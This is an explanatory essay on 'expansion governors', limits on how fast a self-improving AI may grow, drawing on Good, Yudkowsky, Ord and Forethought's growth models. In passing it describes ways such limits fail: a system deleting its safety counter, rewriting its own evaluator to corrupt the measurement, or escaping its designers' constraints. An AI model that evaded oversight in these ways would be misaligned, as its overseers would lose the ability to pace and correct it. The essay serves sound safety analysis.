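# Expansion governors for self-improving AI, and the difference between bounded and unbounded self-improvement

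## What an expansion governor is

An expansion governor is an outside limit on how fast an AI system may improve itself. It allows improvement up to a set level and raises that level in steps. Suppose a developer has an AI model that writes most of the code for its own successor, runs many of the experiments and proposes what to try next. Under the governor, each successor may score at most 10% higher than its predecessor on an agreed index of capability, and at least three months must pass between successors. If the current model scores 100, the next may reach 110 and the one after that 121. If the model works out after a month how to build a system that would score 130, the developer must wait to build it until the third step, nine months in at the earliest, when the limit rises to about 133.

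The figures are only illustrative. With a real governor, somebody would have to choose the index, justify the 10%, run the tests and stop any developer who broke the rule, and each of these would be difficult. The term "expansion governor" is descriptive and has no single author. People who have proposed similar measures call them speed limits, pacing, compute caps (limits on the computing power a developer may use) or a controlled takeoff.

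### The loop that the governor acts on

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, which is then better at the next round of building. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins with Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. Next is the statistician I. J. Good, who remarked in 1959 that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one.

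The full argument is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

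Good regarded the explosion as unquestionable, but these steps don't justify that certainty. They imply that machines would improve, but not how quickly. A machine that can design a better machine might take a week or twenty years to do it, and each gain might be smaller than the last, so that improvement levels off without intervention. How much a governor has to do depends on these growth rates.

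Good also attached a condition that later quotations often leave out. In the passage as Gizmodo reprinted it, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument therefore relies on the machine's cooperation. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not trying to slow development.

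Good pictured a machine that improves. Most people who study the subject today consider a larger unit, a whole research organisation with its staff, models, software tools and chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. His definition includes an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether the gains run away or fizzle out. One of his early examples is an AI that designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, which takes up much of the computing work in training a neural network. The AI did not rewrite itself, but its method made the next generation of AI cheaper to build.

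The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* similarly predicts gains that compound across models, tooling and orchestration (the software that coordinates many AI agents on one job), rather than a single breakthrough.

There are more places to put a limit when the unit that improves itself is an organisation rather than a single program. A lone program that rewrites its own code could in principle improve itself repeatedly overnight on one computer, and the only place to put a limit would be inside the program. An organisation has to buy chips, schedule training runs, approve releases and check results, and someone can delay any of these steps. The need for human review can also slow progress. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has said that as Claude came to write most of the company's code, the time staff needed to review it became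 a new bottleneck. However, an organisation's progress is harder to capture in a single measure. Better tools around a model may double the speed of research while the model itself stays the same, and a governor that tested only the model would not detect the change.

### A measured quantity, a schedule and a means of holding back

A governor needs a quantity that people can measure, such as a score on a set of tests, as in the example above, the computing power used in training, or the number of improvements the system has made since anyone last checked. It also needs a schedule, S(t), which sets the highest level that quantity may reach at each date t. Finally, it needs a way to hold the system back when the quantity reaches S(t). For example, it could block the next training run, move the chips to other work, or let the system keep running but stop it from changing itself.

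Developers could have one or two of these without having a governor. A company that tests its models every month and publishes the scores has a measurement, but the scores don't trigger any action. A company with an emergency switch can stop, but without a schedule it has to debate each time whether to use the switch, and that debate will happen when a more capable model is almost ready and the pressure to continue is greatest.

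The name recalls the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights swing outward as the engine speeds up and close the valve that supplies its steam. That governor holds the engine at a constant speed, and the engine cannot redesign the weights. An expansion governor has to let its limit rise, and it has to act on a system that may come to understand it.

Three other kinds of restriction are easy to confuse with a governor. The table shows the highest score each one would allow at each date for the developer in the example, whose model starts at 100.

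| Months from start | Governor (10% a quarter) | Permanent ban on improvement | One-off pause of six months | Fixed ceiling at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 6 | 121 | 100 | no limit | 150 |
| 9 | 133 | 100 | no limit | 150 |
| 12 | 146 | 100 | no limit | 150 |
| 15 | 161 | 100 | no limit | 150 |

A ban prevents any expansion, but it gives up everything a more capable system might bring. A pause delays development for a fixed time and doesn't restrict what comes after it. If the developer's researchers keep thinking during those six months, the first model after the pause may be a very large jump. A ceiling of 150 would let the developer go from 100 to 150 in a week, which is the kind of jump a governor is meant to prevent, and would then block any further step, however safe. Only a governor limits the size of every step without limiting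 how capable the system can eventually become.

In practice the categories overlap. A regulator can set a ceiling and raise it each time the developer passes an inspection, which makes it a stepped governor that depends on inspections instead of dates. The oldest worked-out proposal takes this form.

### From "controlled ascent" to monthly speed limits

That proposal is in Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky means, roughly, AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He worries about a hard takeoff, a sudden climb from modest ability to far beyond the human level. He argues that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on the system's computing power and how well it rewrites its own code, neither of which is linked to the programmers' progress on Friendliness.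 The system may therefore be ready to take off before it is safe to let it. He proposes asking the AI to hold off while the programmers catch up, a temporary delay he calls a "controlled ascent". He does not think a permanent delay could be justified to the AI.

For primitive systems, he proposes counting every self-improvement the program makes. In a program like Eurisko, an early AI system by Douglas Lenat, this would include each new or better heuristic (a rule of thumb) and each successful parameter adjustment. If, for example, the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day but makes 50,000 within 24 hours, a second piece of code pages the programmers, saves the system's state and shuts it down. The check runs at every improvement rather than once an hour, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

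Yudkowsky then prefers a version without the clock. The counter records improvements that no programmer has validated, and after looking the system over, a programmer presses a switch to clear the count. Ordinary use never reaches the limit of 50,000. If the whole team took two weeks off, they would return to 14,000 unvalidated improvements. To reach the limit in that time, the system would have to average about 3,600 a day, more than three times its normal rate. At 10,000 an hour it would reach the limit in five hours, so the programmers could let it run at full speed only by staying and validating repeatedly. He also makes the response milder, so that at 50,000 the system stops improving itself but stays on, and the save-and-shutdown follows only if the count still reaches 51,000.

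This design has all the parts of a governor. It measures the count of improvements and holds the system back by suspending it, with shutdown as a backup. The schedule allows 50,000 improvements beyond the last human check, so the permitted total rises with each check, as fast as people can keep up. This is attractive because it ties the speed of the machine to the speed of its overseers without anyone having to forecast either. But the limit is only as good as the checking, and a programmer who presses the switch out of habit in effect removes the limit.

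Yudkowsky acknowledges that the counter tracks the number of improvements but not their quality, so it would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good ones. It would also miss a system that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements, and the system might delete the counter after mistaking it for a bug. He calls the device "only a makeshift safeguard", but recommends it for every self-improving system because it is simple and takes little effort to build.

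He has a deeper reservation about systems clever enough to notice that something has switched off their self-improvement. "Beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative," he writes, meaning that the AI must itself have a reason to accept the delay. For mature systems he therefore makes the limit one of the AI's own goals, resting on the belief that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might have bad results. For systems in between he combines the two, with goals that take effect at 50,000 and 51,000 and a hard-coded shutdown at 51,050 in case the goals fail. But a limit that depends on the AI's agreement is no longer external, so the first detailed design for a governor already raises the main doubt about whether governors can last.

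*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) returned to the vocabulary of control. It argues that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, that a controlled one would bring enormous benefit, and that the task is to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. This distinction is about outcomes, so a very fast explosion could still count as controlled if the systems in it had the right aims, and a slow one could still go wrong. A schedule regulates only speed, so the case for it has to be that slower improvement gives people a better chance of finding and correcting mistakes.

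Ord makes most of that case. He argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the development of capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A leading developer would pull further ahead of a rival only a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely. A single AI with bad aims could also deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. A schedule would directly affect the pace of development and the size of the jumps. It would narrow the gap between rivals only if it held back the leader more than the follower. It would help against corruption only by allowing extra time for inspection, so it would not help a developer who did not use that time.

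The restrictions Ord lists are careful monitoring, meaningful human control, speed limits on the increase in capability per month, enforced pauses at various levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. They could come from legislation, industry practice or a company's own policy. Together, the monitoring, monthly limits and pauses form an expansion governor, though Ord does not use that term. His subject is the mathematics of growth, so he does not develop the list or specify what to measure each month and how large an increase to allow.

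Developers' statements had already made those questions practical by the time Ord's paper appeared in late August 2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a post Anthropic published on 4 June 2026 called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also said Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. The post acknowledged that AI systems do not yet improve themselves independently and may never do so, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but one co-author thought some models could be capable of it within two years. The Institute for Security and Technology still sees no consensus on which signals should trigger a pause.

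## Bounded and unbounded self-improvement

A monthly speed limit bounds self-improvement by limiting how fast it happens. Researchers also call self-improvement "bounded" when it reaches a point where it can go no further, when the system has a fixed number of chips, or when it works towards a fixed test. A system bounded in one of these other ways can still grow alarmingly fast. For example, a developer could truthfully say that its system runs on a fixed stock of chips even if the system's ability doubled every month. Anyone who designs or judges a governor therefore has to know which kind of bound is meant.

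### What "bounded" can mean

Self-improvement is intrinsically bounded if it levels off without anyone holding it back. The simplest model is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which A is capability, k sets the early rate of growth and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the last term is negligible and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack information about many fields, and limitations in the AI that starts the process may stall it before it nears any of these limits.

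*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives reasons why growth might slow much sooner. Feedback and evaluation of the quality the loop needs may not scale fast enough, or the loop may need explosively growing resources to keep going. Physical work, such as making better chips, is also hard to speed up arbitrarily. The paper treats the dynamics as poorly understood and leaves open which of these will happen.

AI capability very probably has some ceiling, but how high it is remains an open question. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. If people would lose control of AI at twice its present capability, a natural ceiling at a thousand times that level would not protect them.

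Self-improvement is externally bounded if something outside the system keeps it under a schedule, regardless of what the system could otherwise reach. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) allows for such a limit in its equations by making the growth rate of capability depend on current capability, on compute, data, energy and capital, and on a "policy input" that represents allocation, deployment and safety constraints. A governor is a rule for setting that input. The bound lasts only while somebody enforces the rule, and it doesn't show what the system would do without it.

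A system may also be bounded by its processor time, memory and data. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a control program that starts from a small seed of code and rewrites itself as it gains experience. The paper calls this program bounded partly because its resources are limited, as they are in every physical system. The program is also bounded by its mission, which sets its goals and constraints, and by its architecture, because it may never rewrite certain parts of itself. The main example is the part that manages its motivations, since a system that could rewrite that part might escape its designers' constraints.

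None of these limits restricts how fast the system improves. Even with a fixed stock of chips, its capability can grow, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Self-improvement of this kind, through better algorithms and training methods alone, is a software feedback loop, and it could run for a long time inside a resource bound. The limits that Nivel and colleagues choose are also part of the system itself. They want a machine that works for long periods without its designers and that no outside operator can control directly. It takes instructions only indirectly and weighs them against what it already knows. An expansion governor instead needs a limit that holds regardless of how the system evaluates it.

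In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish bounded from open-ended self-improvement by who or what judges the improvement. Self-improvement is bounded when the system improves against a fixed external evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker. It is open-ended when the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. In their account, bounded improvement converges, but open-ended improvement need not converge. Nearly all the surveyed papers study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic signal and human audits of the results, though the survey can observe the leading laboratories only through what they publish.

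This distinction matters to a governor because a system that can rewrite its own evaluator may also corrupt the measurement the governor relies on. The distinction does not indicate how fast a system improves. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a system could complete a fixed set of tests in an afternoon and its improvement would still be bounded.

### Building an equal and improving without limit

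Good's argument for an intelligence explosion goes from one machine that designs a better machine to a series of ever better machines. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, distinguishes the ability to build an equal from the ability to build something better, which this argument can conflate. Suppose people build an AI that is their equal. The AI can then do what they did and build an equal of its own. This does not show that either people or the AI can build something better, let alone keep doing so without limit. Even if the series continued for ever, each machine might be only as capable as the one before it.

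Hall also distinguishes how fast a program runs from what it can learn. He calculates that ten years of hardware progress at the historical rate would let the same human-level program run 1,000 times as fast and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Such a program would be formidable, but extra speed alone would not let it learn anything the slower version could not eventually learn.

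In the 1940s, John von Neumann considered a similar question about machines that build other machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his idea of a critical size. Machines below it build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process "can become explosive". Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely, and Zhang and colleagues offer the threshold only as an analogy for language models, because there is no single scale for measuring a model's complexity. In their review, most current self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds.

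Hall uses the word "universality" for the level, if there is one, at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. He takes seriously the case that no such level exists. Animals learn, but only up to a clear ceiling, and chimpanzees will never create an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Learning programs such as Eurisko made a promising start and then stopped making progress. More generally, a program learns quickly only if it favours some kinds of answer over others, and the more strongly it does so, the narrower the range of things it can learn.

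Hall replies with the example of the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and fixed habits of thought, but the community outlives its members and has replaced its basic theories many times. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine equal to a human scientist, they can build a community of such machines, so he concludes that universality is possible. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a community that has met no limit so far may still meet one. Progress also takes resources. Ord points out that keeping up the historical improvement in computer chips has taken growing amounts of labour and capital.

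Hall thought any takeoff would be slower because it would need a whole community of research-level AIs. He also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers before they worked as programmers, which looks wrong now that an AI writes most of its developer's code. His distinction between bounded and unbounded self-improvement still holds. A system whose score rises by one point a century is unbounded, because it eventually passes every level, but it would need no governor.

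### From steady growth to a singularity

Speed therefore needs a classification of its own, and Ord provides one. Let A be some measure of capability, and suppose that its rate of growth depends only on its current level:

dA/dt = f(A)

The function f describes how much a system of capability A contributes to further improvement. Many models assume that f(A) = kA^r, where k is a constant and r represents returns. If r is 0, capability grows linearly. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that capability passes every finite level before some finite date t*. The value of r for real AI research is an empirical question.

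In these models, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power for f and is not true of growth in general. His test works by adding up time. Near level A, capability grows at the rate f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding the times for all the small gains from the starting level A₀ upwards gives the date at which capability would become infinite:

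t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f stays positive at every higher level of capability, growth is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If the integral is infinite, capability may rise extremely fast but remains finite at every date.

The table compares three rules. Under each, capability starts at 10 and initially grows at a rate of 10 a year. The logarithm is to base 10.

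| f(A) | Years to reach 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion | Date at which A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 25.3 | never |
| A log A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.7 | never |
| A²/10 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99999 | just under 1 | year 1 |

With f(A) = A, every tenfold increase in capability takes 2.3 years. With f(A) = A log A, every squaring takes 1.6 years, whether from 10 to 100 or from a million to a trillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability still never becomes infinite. With f(A) = A²/10, nearly all the growth happens just before the end of the first year.

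The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind. Raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1 makes growth singular. Ord describes one way A log A might arise, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. If good ideas become harder to find, or researchers duplicate one another's work, growth could easily fall outside this gap. If improvement were continuous, he would treat the possibility of growth within the gap as little more than a footnote.

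### Improvement in cycles

But improvement comes in steps, because each model has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next. Ord writes this as Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), where Aₙ is capability after n steps. If each step takes six months, only a finite number fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at that date however steeply f rises. The rule f(A) = A², which gives infinite capability in finite time in the continuous equation, gives double-exponential growth here.

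Singular growth becomes possible again only if the trips get shorter. Ord calls the length of the nth trip its generation time, Tₙ, and proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite number, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.
- The gains in capability add up without limit, so that Aₙ eventually passes every level.

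The proof has three cases. If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, so capability is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a fixed level however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains do not, capability passes every level before a fixed date, which is the start date plus the sum of the generation times.

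Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop whose nth generation takes 1/n units of time, while each trip multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. The gains are enormous, but the generation times add up to infinity, so growth is not singular. He then imagines generation times that shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, with a gain of only 1/n on the nth trip. These times add up to about 100 units and the gains add up without limit, so growth is singular. Singular growth is driven by the shortening of the cycle, and the size of each gain matters much less.

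Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is a curiosity in Ord's continuous equations, but he regards it as the default once cycles take time, because generation times are very unlikely to reach zero.

### What a minimum generation time achieves

If a governor enforces a minimum generation time of, say, six months, infinitely many generations would take infinite time, so singular growth is impossible. This simple rule gives a strong guarantee without requiring overseers to know f, which is what they are least likely to know.

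*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out dates for milestones that included self-improving AI. Ord takes a simple example from the essay, in which AI researchers running on computers do the work that makes computers faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so the speed in the model becomes infinite at year 4.

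Now suppose that a governor forbids any doubling to take less than six months.

| Year | Speed without a limit | Speed with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 6 | none defined | 256 |
| 8 | none defined | 4,096 |
| 10 | none defined | 65,536 |

The governor does nothing until year 3.5, because until then the loop is slow enough to satisfy the rule. At year 4, when the ungoverned model diverges, the governor holds the system to 16 times its starting speed. From then on speed quadruples every year, reaching 65,536 times the starting value by year 10. The minimum has replaced a singularity with exponential growth, which most people would still consider fast.

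The singularity would probably not have arrived even without an enforced minimum. Ord expects that each loop can only get so short. Growth would then speed up as machines took over the work, settle into a fast exponential once generation times reached that floor, and level off later. An enforced minimum is useful in practice because it replaces a floor nobody knows with a longer one that people have chosen. Even growth that keeps its present shape could be dangerous if it ran faster. Ord notes that at ten times the human-only pace, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

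The minimum also has to apply to every loop that matters. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving the way a model is first trained takes months, and improving the scaffold takes seconds. The scaffold is the tools, instructions and other software around a model that let it carry out tasks. A governor that spaced new models six months apart would still allow the scaffold to change thousands of times in between. Ord thinks, though, that improving the scaffold without changing the model would soon stop producing gains.

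A schedule can fail the same test that Ord applies to growth. Suppose a regulator allows capability to grow in steps of 10%, makes the developer wait three months for the first step and then, as trust builds, makes each later wait a tenth shorter than the one before. The waits add up to 3/0.1 = 30 months, so the schedule permits every finite level of capability before month 30. A regulator who rewards good behaviour with shorter waits therefore also has to set a minimum wait. The same danger applies to Yudkowsky's counter, which lets a system continue as soon as a programmer has validated its recent changes. Checking by people takes some minimum time, but that minimum can disappear if AI takes over the checking, even if nobody changes the rule.

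### Why the size of each step needs a limit too

A minimum generation time limits how often a system can improve itself, but not how much it improves each time. Suppose a developer obeys a six-month minimum, and each cycle squares a quantity that starts at 2. The quantity grows to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4,294,967,296. That takes five cycles, or two and a half years, and a sixth would bring it above 18 billion billion.

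A limit on step size is also not enough by itself. If each step may add at most 10%, but the first step takes three months and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into six months.

Together, the two limits bound capability at any given date. If every cycle takes at least T and multiplies capability by at most g, then by date t at most t/T cycles have finished, and capability is at most g^(t/T) times its starting value. With steps of 10% and a six-month minimum, capability after ten years is at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times its starting value. Solomonoff's loop reached 65,536 times its starting value in the same period with the same minimum, because each step doubled capability.

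A governor's limit on step size must specify a scale, because the size of a step depends on the scale used to measure it. Squaring a large number, for example, is a very large increase on an ordinary scale but only a doubling on a logarithmic one. The choice of scale does not affect whether growth is singular, because if a quantity passes every finite level, so does its logarithm.

### A bound at every date, with no final ceiling

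Restrictions on the length and size of cycles together form a rate limit, which caps how fast capability may rise. A level limit is a ceiling that capability may never pass. This ceiling is the same for all dates, whereas a rate limit produces a separate maximum, S(t), for each date, and these maximums can keep rising forever.

A system under a rising schedule can therefore be both bounded and unbounded, because its capability has a known limit on every date but no final ceiling. If the schedule of 10% a quarter from a starting score of 100 continued, the permitted score would pass 1,000 after six years and three months, and 10,000 six years after that. The schedule would eventually permit any level. The lack of a final ceiling is the central difference between governed expansion and a permanent cap.

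A schedule can also rise forever and still have a ceiling. If the limit starts at 100 and rises by 10, then 5, then 2.5, with each increase half the previous one, it never reaches 120. A developer who agreed to "continued increases" on those terms would have agreed to a level limit.

A finite value at every date is a weak limit, because any growth that is not singular has one, including the double exponential in the table above that went from 10 to 1 trillion in less than six years. Without a governor, nobody knows the value beforehand. With a schedule, overseers know now the highest level they will face next spring, so they can prepare tests and safeguards for it. This is useful only if the schedule keeps that level below what they can handle.

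A rate limit also does not protect against a level of capability that would be dangerous however slowly the system reached it. Suppose that no available safeguard works above a score of 200. At 10% a quarter, the schedule permits 214 after two years. Overseers would know the date in advance and could use the time to build better safeguards, but if they failed, the schedule would still allow the system to pass 200. The only remedy is a temporary level limit, which halts further increases until someone has shown that the next step is safe.

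### Fixed or expanding reach

All of this takes the growth rule f as given. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask what makes gains continue or die away for an AI agent that drafts code and revises it in repeated rounds. Their answer depends on whether the agent's reach, the set of changes it can make with its model and tools, stays fixed or expands. They therefore call the result a "stationarity dichotomy".

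The argument is about how much each round adds to a draft's quality score. If nothing within the agent's reach can score above some ceiling B, all future gains together cannot exceed the distance from the starting score to B. An agent that starts at 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.9 can gain at most 0.5 over all the rounds it will ever run, so its gains must shrink towards zero. If instead the agent's reach keeps expanding enough for every round to add at least some fixed positive amount, the score eventually passes any ceiling. The authors checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and they say that the result is elementary and that the difficulty lies in the assumptions.

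Shrinking gains are evidence of a ceiling on self-improvement but do not prove that one exists. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues claim that an agent whose reach expands while its gains shrink will still level off, but Ord's second condition shows that this is too strong. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, yet their sum eventually passes any level, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to gain 10 points.

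The choice of score also matters. The paper's basic theorem uses a score that cannot exceed 1, so gains must shrink even if the agent is becoming far more useful. If an agent goes from getting 90% of tasks right to 99% and then 99.9%, its score rises by nine percentage points and then by less than one, while its average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal would have no fixed maximum.

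The paper applies the argument to an agent that has a frozen model but can rewrite its own scaffold. The conclusion rests on two explicit assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can expand the agent's reach while the model stays the same. For example, an agent might write a script for testing one part of a program in isolation, then reuse it in later rounds to check changes it previously could not. The second is that every model has a ceiling that no scaffold it could build would let it pass. If both hold, freezing the model guarantees that improvement eventually stops. The agent's behaviour may still be unsteady before then, with large gains between one assessment of the model and the next. According to the paper, running several agents and picking the best answer reaches the ceiling sooner but does not raise it.

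The evidence is consistent with levelling off but does not establish the cause. In one experiment, agents based on two Claude models had four rounds each to fix 55 real software faults, in 1,650 runs. For the stronger model, the average gain from each further round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. But tasks the agent had already solved could add nothing more, and the remaining tasks were harder, so the average would have fallen even without a ceiling. The paper also covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered fell from one change to the next. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools arrived, so it may just be how both people and machines finish a piece of work.

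A better experiment would hold the model fixed, start with a scaffold that has no tools, and add abilities one at a time: running tests, then searching code, then writing new tools and keeping them. If the share of solvable tasks stayed flat, the hypothesis about expanding reach would fail for these scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify this experiment but have not run it.

Whoever sets a minimum generation time must therefore decide without that result whether a new scaffold around an old model counts as a new cycle. Leading developers' safety frameworks mostly call for a fresh assessment after training events, according to the same paper, so a governor modelled on them would not count it. If Ord is right that such loops soon stop producing gains, this omission matters little. If scaffolds can extend a frozen model's abilities a long way before reaching a limit, much of the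 system's progress could happen in cycles the governor doesn't count. Until someone has measured how far a frozen model can go, counting substantial scaffold changes is safer, though it will cause some false alarms.

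## Estimating how fast AI would improve without a limit

Whoever sets a schedule also needs to know how fast the system would improve without one. If improvement would level off early by itself, a governor would take effort to build and run but add little safety. If the time the system takes to double its ability would fall from months to days, the governor has to be working before that starts, because overseers would not have time to build one afterward. Nobody can yet predict which will happen, but a fairly simple model from economics shows what the outcome depends on.

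### When research speeds itself up

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, applies it to AI software, meaning everything except the chips: algorithms, data, training methods and scaffolds. Let S be the number of equally good AI researchers that a developer could run on a fixed stock of chips. In its simplest form the model is:

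growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and a is a constant. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If labour stays the same, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

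While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, labour equals chips multiplied by efficiency, or L = K × S, where K is the stock of chips. If K stays fixed, the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each improvement then speeds up research by adding to the workforce more than it slows research by using up easy ideas. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

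Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a worked example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Progress slows if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it takes one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (slowing) | Months taken | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months taken |
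|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. In the accelerating case, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times add up to eight months, which means that in this model infinitely many doublings happen within that time.

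Forethought calls the ratio λ/β "returns to software R&D" and writes it as r. Ord also uses r, but for the power in dA/dt = kA^r, which in this model equals 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is when progress accelerates, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, Forethought's r is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, Forethought's is still 1.2 but Ord's is 1.05, and the doubling times shrink only half as fast. Using one paper's r in the other's formula therefore gives the wrong speed. Calling Forethought's quantity the "returns ratio" would help avoid this confusion.

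Growth can be fast even while it is slowing. Forethought considers a returns ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A designer therefore can't tell whether a governor is necessary just from knowing that growth would eventually fizzle out. With a ratio of 3, growth would speed up, and the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

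### Forethought's simulations

Forethought simulated what would happen after a developer replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumed that the stock of chips would stay constant from then on and that nobody would pause the work to understand it or check its safety.

Research also needs chips for experiments, so the full model adds a third number, alpha (α), for labour's contribution relative to experiments. With the chips for experiments fixed, progress accelerates only if λ × α is greater than β. Forethought's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so λ × α is 0.3, slightly more than β. Each doubling would then take about 3.5% less time than the last. If β were 0.35 instead, each doubling would take about 3.5% more time than the last.

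The simulations randomly draw three main quantities from the ranges below, and a less important fourth, λ × α, from the range 0.15 to 0.6.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns ratio at that point | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

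Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here includes recent gains from both chips and software, so software alone would have to match their combined gains. Allowing for the time needed to train new systems hardly changes the results. A version in which AI takes over the research gradually raises the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year to about 32%, though that version also uses more favourable starting values.

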